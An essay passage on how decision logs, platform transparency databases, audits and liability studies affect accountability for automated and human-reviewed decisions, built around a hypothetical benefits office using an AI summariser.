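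The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists what a platform must submit. One yes-or-no field records whether automated means detected the content, and another records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The platform must also describe the facts it relied on and give the dates of the content and the decision.

The statements platforms submit have no field for who the reviewer was, how long she spent, what the software recommended or whether the user later won an appeal. The date fields don't include times, so a reader can't detect someone approving hundreds of removals in a minute. Platforms submit a statement only when they restrict something, so decisions to leave a post alone are missing. Nobody can calculate an approval rate or a catch rate from this data.

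According to the Commission's summary, 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The other 57% include partially automated decisions, so people didn't necessarily make all of them unaided. In a partially automated decision, a moderator might have considered the case carefully or just clicked "approve" on the software's suggestion. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) studied 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that the vast majority of decisions were enforced automatically. It covered different platforms and dates, so its finding doesn't contradict the 43%, but a reader could get a very different impression of human involvement from each source.

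### Entries that don't match the platforms' reports

Platforms also publish periodic reports on their moderation, which researchers can check against the statements platforms submit to the DSA Transparency Database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The table compares some of these statements with the platforms' own reports, which covered somewhat different dates.

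| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 95% of removals automated | 45% automated |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 94% of removed content removed automatically |
| X | No automation of any kind | 37% of actions on content and 74% of actions on accounts automated |

TikTok's entries showed more automation than its report did, so readers can't correct for such mismatches by assuming that platforms always understate it. Facebook's mismatch might come from a difference in definition. Its owner, Meta, says people check the accuracy of its automated systems, and Trujillo and colleagues (2023) suggest that Meta may therefore have called the decisions "partially automated". They disagree with that choice because nobody is involved when the software removes the post.

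In its entries, X reported acting on every item on the day a user posted it, without any automation, and labeled 99.8% of the items "synthetic media", a category that includes AI-generated content. This uniformity suggests that X's software was filling in default values, although the data can't confirm it. Someone who took the entries at face value would conclude that X had a large team of moderators who worked very quickly.

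Some wrong entries had innocent causes. Snapchat attributed a few hundred statements to "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that EU countries appoint to report illegal content, before any country had appointed one. Snapchat had an internal programme with the same name. About 83% of YouTube's statements had a keyword for the type of violation, but the keyword was always "other", because YouTube hadn't finished matching its own categories to the database's.

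The Commission standardised the platforms' reports from July 2025 and adjusted the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements from the second half of that year. X still marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, and Meta still marked none as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated, although its own report gave very high levels of full automation.

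Many decisions also seem to be missing from the database. YouTube reported taking almost 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, excluding advertisements, but the database contained about 170,000. The figures for LinkedIn were 4 million and 150,000. Facebook's totals were much closer, at 172 million and 184 million. Trujillo and colleagues (2026) caution that platforms may count actions differently in their reports and in the database, and that comparing the totals can't show which is right. The comparison also wouldn't reveal actions missing from both.

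Even correct performance figures can falsely reassure readers. YouTube's report gave its automated moderation of users' content an accuracy of 98.92% but a recall, the share of real violations that the system finds, of only 0.15%. If both figures describe the same set of posts, a million posts would contain about 10,800 violations, of which the system found 16. Accuracy would still be high because almost 99% of the posts broke no rule, so a reader who saw only that figure might see no reason to doubt the system. The recall for advertisements was 99.96%, so YouTube may have calculated the two recall figures in different ways, and the 0.15% may not describe how well its moderation works.

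The database's structure partly causes these problems. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found some gains in transparency but concluded that the structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that platforms rarely fill in the link to the law or rule behind a decision, and that vague entries can still formally comply. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it constantly runs consistency checks on the data, but these checks can probably find an empty field more easily than a decision falsely labelled "not automated".

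Researchers could find these faults only because the data were public, which is a good argument in the database's favour. Experts can use a visible log to expose an untrustworthy organisation even if most people never open it. But these studies tested the quality of the data and didn't measure whether seeing the database changed anyone's trust in a platform.

### When is the trust deserved?

Evidence should raise a reader's trust only if a trustworthy office is more likely to produce it than an untrustworthy one. Suppose the warehouse claimant knows that her office is either version A, whose reviewers catch 90% of errors, or version B, whose reviewers catch 13.6%, and considers both equally likely. Let a and b be the chances that versions A and B would produce the evidence she sees. Her new estimate that the office is version A should be:

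a ÷ (a + b)

The table assumes that version A's reviewers open the most important document in 90% of cases and version B's in 20%.

| What she sees | Chance in version A | Chance in version B | Her estimate that it is version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 97% approval rate | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Reviewer opened the letter | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Reviewer didn't open the letter | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| An outside auditor planted 20 errors and reviewers caught 18 | 29% | Almost 0% | Over 99% |

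The approval rate shouldn't change her mind, because it is the same in both versions. If seeing thousands of human approvals reassures her, the log has raised her trust without giving her a reason for it.

Her entry shows that R-112 didn't open the letter, so her trust in the office should fall sharply. The entry has helped her by giving her a good reason to appeal, though the office may see her loss of trust as a failure of transparency. If the entry had shown that R-112 had opened the letter and given a reason that dealt with the medical advice, she could sensibly have trusted the office more, even while disagreeing with it.

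The value of that evidence depends on how hard it is to fake. Suppose version B's manager learns that claimants check whether reviewers opened their documents. He changes the software so that reviewers must open every document before approving, but gives them no more time to read. Version B's log now shows "opened the letter" in every case, so the correct estimate after seeing that entry falls from 82% to 47%. A claimant who doesn't know about the change will still estimate 82%. O'Neill points out that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness because others would otherwise easily see through them.

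The auditor's test is much harder to fake if reviewers can't recognise the planted errors. The claimant has to trust the auditor, but she can understand the result without knowing about prompts or hash chains. The test would also avoid giving the audit to professionals and only public relations to the public, an arrangement O'Neill rejects.

The office could publish the test result once a year and give each claimant her own log entry in plain language, with instructions for appealing. It shouldn't judge this policy by whether claimants' average trust goes up, because a manager with that target could meet it by leaving out the field that shows which documents reviewers opened.

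## Whom does the log hold to account?

A decision log mostly holds the reviewer to account, because each entry has her name on it. The people who chose the AI system, set the workload and designed the screen may have done more to cause a mistake, but an ordinary log has no record of them.

In the warehouse case, R-112 deserves some of the blame because she never opened the doctor's letter. But the supplier's summary didn't mention it, and reading its 400 words would have taken more than half of the 2.7 minutes her manager allowed per case. When the claimant's lawyer asks who was responsible, the office can produce a record with R-112's name and the exact time, but it may have nothing similar for the manager or the supplier.

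### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person who works with an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

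One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports still focused on the pilots' errors. One CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

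Another example is closer to a decision log. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. One camera had filmed the road, and another the safety driver looking down just before the impact. Television stations replayed both clips, and within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that its self-driving mode switched off the automatic braking Volvo had built into the car. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. The camera had recorded her looking away from the road, but there was no comparable footage of anyone deciding to disable the automatic braking.

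The best reply to Elish is that operators are sometimes at fault, and a good record can clear those who aren't. Police said the Uber driver had been streaming a television show. Elish also accepts that some automated systems don't create moral crumple zones. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

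The Therac-25 case suggests that operators are at most risk when the evidence about them comes out first. R-112's five-item entry would put her in that position. The full entry, with its saved copy of the screen, would show that she ignored a letter but also that the summary never mentioned it. Elish's argument is therefore a stronger objection to logs that record only the reviewer than to logging in general. (She also writes about public blame, mainly in America, and not about legal liability.)

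### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that most research finds people bad at this, so the rules give the public a false sense of security. The rules also shift responsibility from agency leaders and suppliers to frontline staff.

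Green's clearest example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to give it to officers.

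Green thinks an agency that distrusts a system enough to need frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. Human review lets the agency promote the system's strengths while playing down its influence on decisions. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

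Courts can contradict themselves in a similar way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges kept their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless unless it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

The evidence that oversight usually works badly doesn't show that it has to. Green acknowledges that child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County rejected many wrong scores. He says we don't yet know how much a better design could help, and cites evidence that people do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. He doesn't want to remove human reviewers altogether. Before an agency uses a system, he would make it justify the system in writing, test whether staff can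 oversee it, and win public approval. A law could require both human review and these tests, so his evidence counts mainly against laws that assume review will be good.

This reply doesn't answer another of Green's points. He thinks that police shouldn't use facial recognition at all, and that excellent reviewers would make it harder to get rid of. Whether he is right depends on what the technology does to people, and nobody can settle that from a decision log.

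### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

A reviewer can also be blamed for disagreeing with the AI system. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist sued by a patient or the patient's family over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions and answered "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The table shows how many answered no, siding with the patient.

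| What the mock jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56% | 64–65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64–65% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. In the brain case, the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher when the AI caught the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was six points lower than with no AI, a difference that could be chance.

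In the fifth version, the AI found the problem, but jurors were more lenient here too because they learned that half of its positive findings were false alarms. With that many false alarms, a competent radiologist will sometimes have to reject a finding. Bernstein suspects that people who aren't told about false alarms imagine AI "gets everything perfect", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

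The 1% figure is easier to misread. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI finds ten, misses ten and raises ten false alarms. About 1% of the 980 scans it clears contain a bleed, but it has missed half the bleeds. A jury should therefore also hear what share of bleeds the system finds.

In a real case, a jury could learn of the disagreement only if someone had kept the AI's finding. The article *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store AI findings permanently with the images. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes the resulting incentive in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026): "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Radiologists who protect themselves by agreeing with doubtful findings will send more patients for unnecessary tests.

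The same team found one possible protection in a follow-up with 282 mock jurors. The radiologist again rejected a correct AI warning about a brain bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. This is another reason to record a reviewer's judgment before she sees the recommendation. But a second reading takes time, and a hospital could reduce the first one to a quick click. AJMC (2026) also points out that it is unknown whether reading twice helps when the AI misses the problem.

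Agreeing with an AI system also seems to protect doctors in treatment decisions. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose, then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. The table regroups the average ratings from 1,202 American adults by the dose the doctor gave.

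| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added only 0.29. German doctors, whose colleagues act as experts in malpractice cases, also thought it less reasonable to reject advice to give the standard dose than to accept it (5.31 compared with 6.03).

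These percentages don't predict verdicts, because the participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and rival experts and argue with each other. A benefits reviewer is also more likely to face her manager than a jury. But if her manager reasons as the mock jurors did, R-112 will be safer approving a bad refusal than rejecting a good one.

### When an audit becomes a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check whether an organisation has a system of controls, and spend less effort checking the work itself. The organisation learns to produce whatever the auditors can check. An audit can then become a ritual that reassures outsiders but gives them little information about the quality of the work. A monthly check for missing signatures at the benefits office would be a good example, and the written justifications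 that Green wants from agencies could become another.

Auditors can't redo everyone's work, so they can reasonably check controls instead, if those controls are effective. Whether a particular audit has become a ritual is therefore a question of fact.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* governs software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check such a tool for bias, and must tell the public and applicants that they use it, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The law concerns periodic audits of tools, not logs of individual decisions, but it relies on a similar hope that a published record will make organisations behave better. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the law leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm,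 what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing report could mean that an employer uses no covered software, has decided that its software isn't covered, or is breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

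The city's enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city department struggled to identify violations, particularly when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a secondary source, reports that state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

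Power's thesis fits the department's reviews fairly well, if they did miss that many problems. It fits the employers less well, because Power describes organisations that produce too much reassuring paperwork, and most of these employers published none. The state auditors exposed the weak reviews by checking the same companies again, much as blind re-review can expose a careless approval. Neither investigation measured whether hiring had become less biased.

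### Does the record lead to accountability?

Bovens's definition of accountability requires that someone can question the actor and that the actor may face consequences. Anyone evaluating a log should check for both, and also whether errors fall, because an office can punish people without improving its decisions. The table lists suggested checks for the benefits office.

| Question | Good evidence | Poor substitute |
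|---|---|---|
| Does anyone outside the team read the log? | A list of who opened which entries, and when | A right of access that nobody has used |
| Can the reader get answers? | Her questions and the office's replies | A contact address |
| Can she impose a consequence? | Repaid benefits, a changed target, a cancelled contract | A disciplinary policy |
| Do errors then fall? | Catch rates from seeded cases, before and after | Fewer complaints |

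New York's law falls short on the first question, because nobody can read an audit that an employer never published. A log that a manager reads only to rank reviewers by speed would satisfy the first three questions, at least for the reviewers, but might fail the last.

The last question needs a comparison, since errors may fall because the supplier improved the system. A large agency could choose half of its teams at random, have colleagues question the reviewers in those teams about their logged decisions, and plant the same errors in both halves. If questioning raised the share of planted errors that reviewers catch from 50% to 70%, the agency would need about 93 planted errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if people on the same team tend to make the same mistakes.

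It also matters who faces the consequence. Suppose the missing medical letters cause 150 wrong refusals a month, split evenly between the three reviewers. If the office disciplines R-112 and she never misses another letter, that prevents 50 refusals a month. Making the supplier put the letters back in the summary could prevent most of the 150.

### Records that led to a remedy

Records have sometimes helped to right a wrong, but not always the records that named the person at the end of the chain. Fujitsu's fault reports helped to discredit the Horizon data used to convict sub-postmasters. Cigna's internal records revealed that it had refused claims in batches, though the patients' lawsuit continues.

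The man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested sued the city, which settled in 2024. The city agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match. It also agreed to audit earlier cases in which police had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. This time the department bore the consequence, and its old case records let auditors look for other people with the same complaint.

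The warehouse claimant would probably have won her appeal without the log. A decision log could be most useful to claimants after such an appeal, when the office could use it to find other refusals in which the reviewer left a medical letter unopened, and reopen those claims without waiting for people to appeal. With only the five-item entries, the office would have to search every refused claimant's file by hand.

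### Logging managers and suppliers

Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage to a customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know who approved the release and whether anyone had authorised an emergency fix. The benefits office could record similar decisions beside its reviewers' entries. For the warehouse claim, they might look like this:

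| Date | Decision | Made by | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Employ three reviewers for 10,000 cases a month | Office manager | Estimate of 2.7 minutes a case; no test of how many errors they would catch |
| 10 March | Send only recommendations with a confidence score below 0.60 to a senior reviewer | Office manager | Senior reviewer could take 200 cases a month |
| 1 April | Clear every case within five days | Regional director | Complaints about delays |
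| 12 May | Introduce prompt version 14 | Supplier, with the office manager's approval | Test on 50 claims, none with a medical letter |

The claim scored 0.71, so a threshold of 0.75 would have sent it to a senior reviewer, who might have opened the letter. The senior reviewer could take only 200 cases a month, which may have been a good reason for the manager to choose 0.60, but someone can now ask the manager whether he should have hired another senior reviewer. The referee or an auditor can also ask the supplier why its test included no medical letters.

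The office should also log the system's measured error rates, with the date of each measurement. If R-112 overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong, anyone judging her can see how often the system made mistakes in similar cases. Bernstein's experiment suggests that they would judge her more leniently, and she might be less afraid to disagree with the system.

This part of the log would take little time to keep. If managers and the supplier make 20 such decisions a month and spend 15 minutes recording each, the total is five hours a month.

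Managers can game their entries as easily as reviewers can, by writing "operational needs" every time. A supplier may call its tests trade secrets and refuse to disclose them unless the contract requires it to. Adding more names could let everyone blame someone else, so each decision needs one named owner. An outside auditor should read these entries, since a manager is unlikely to investigate his own staffing plan.

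Decisions to leave a problem alone are the hardest to capture. Elish writes that clogged filters had caused trouble for weeks before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, but managers hadn't shut down the reactor to deal with them. The early headlines blamed the operators. Suppose a reviewer at the benefits office had complained in April that scanned letters took two minutes to load, and the manager had decided to wait for next year's budget. An entry for that decision would help explain why R-112 didn't open the letter in May.
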